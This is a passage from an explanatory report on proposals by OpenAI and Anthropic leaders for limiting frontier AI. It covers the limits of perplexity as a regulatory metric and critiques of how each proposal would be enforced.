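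A regulator could not directly compare two companies' perplexity figures, because perplexity depends on how each model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a whole passage, but the first divides it into 100 tokens and the second into 150. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has a perplexity of 8^(100/150), or 4. The second would look much more capable, even though both predicted the passage equally well.

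Companies could agree on a standard text and a common unit, but other problems would remain. According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

### Objections to both proposals

OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce its limits and what role governments would have. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little unfair, because it would be a real limit if a company had to prove that it could monitor its models before passing a threshold. But if companies could raise the limits themselves whenever their confidence grew, the proposal would have the same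 weakness as their existing frameworks. Sam Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

Amodei is clearer about enforcement, which invites a different objection. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei had thought a great deal about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also warned that rules only the largest companies could afford to follow would let those companies write the rules and keep out competitors. A law could partly address the second worry by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier. The first is harder to address, because a regulator would be little help without the power to block a model, and it might misuse that power or get a decision badly wrong.

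Mowshowitz has nearly the opposite concern in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He supports much of the plan but doubts that risk assessments and audits would constrain companies enough. A company could write whatever satisfied the law, and he points out that Anthropic already has one document for SB 53 and another for its real policy. He also thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

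Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer joined it. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states is a reason to reject a pause only if China does not join. His other reasons against a pause are AI's great benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe this was impossible, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find this out in time.
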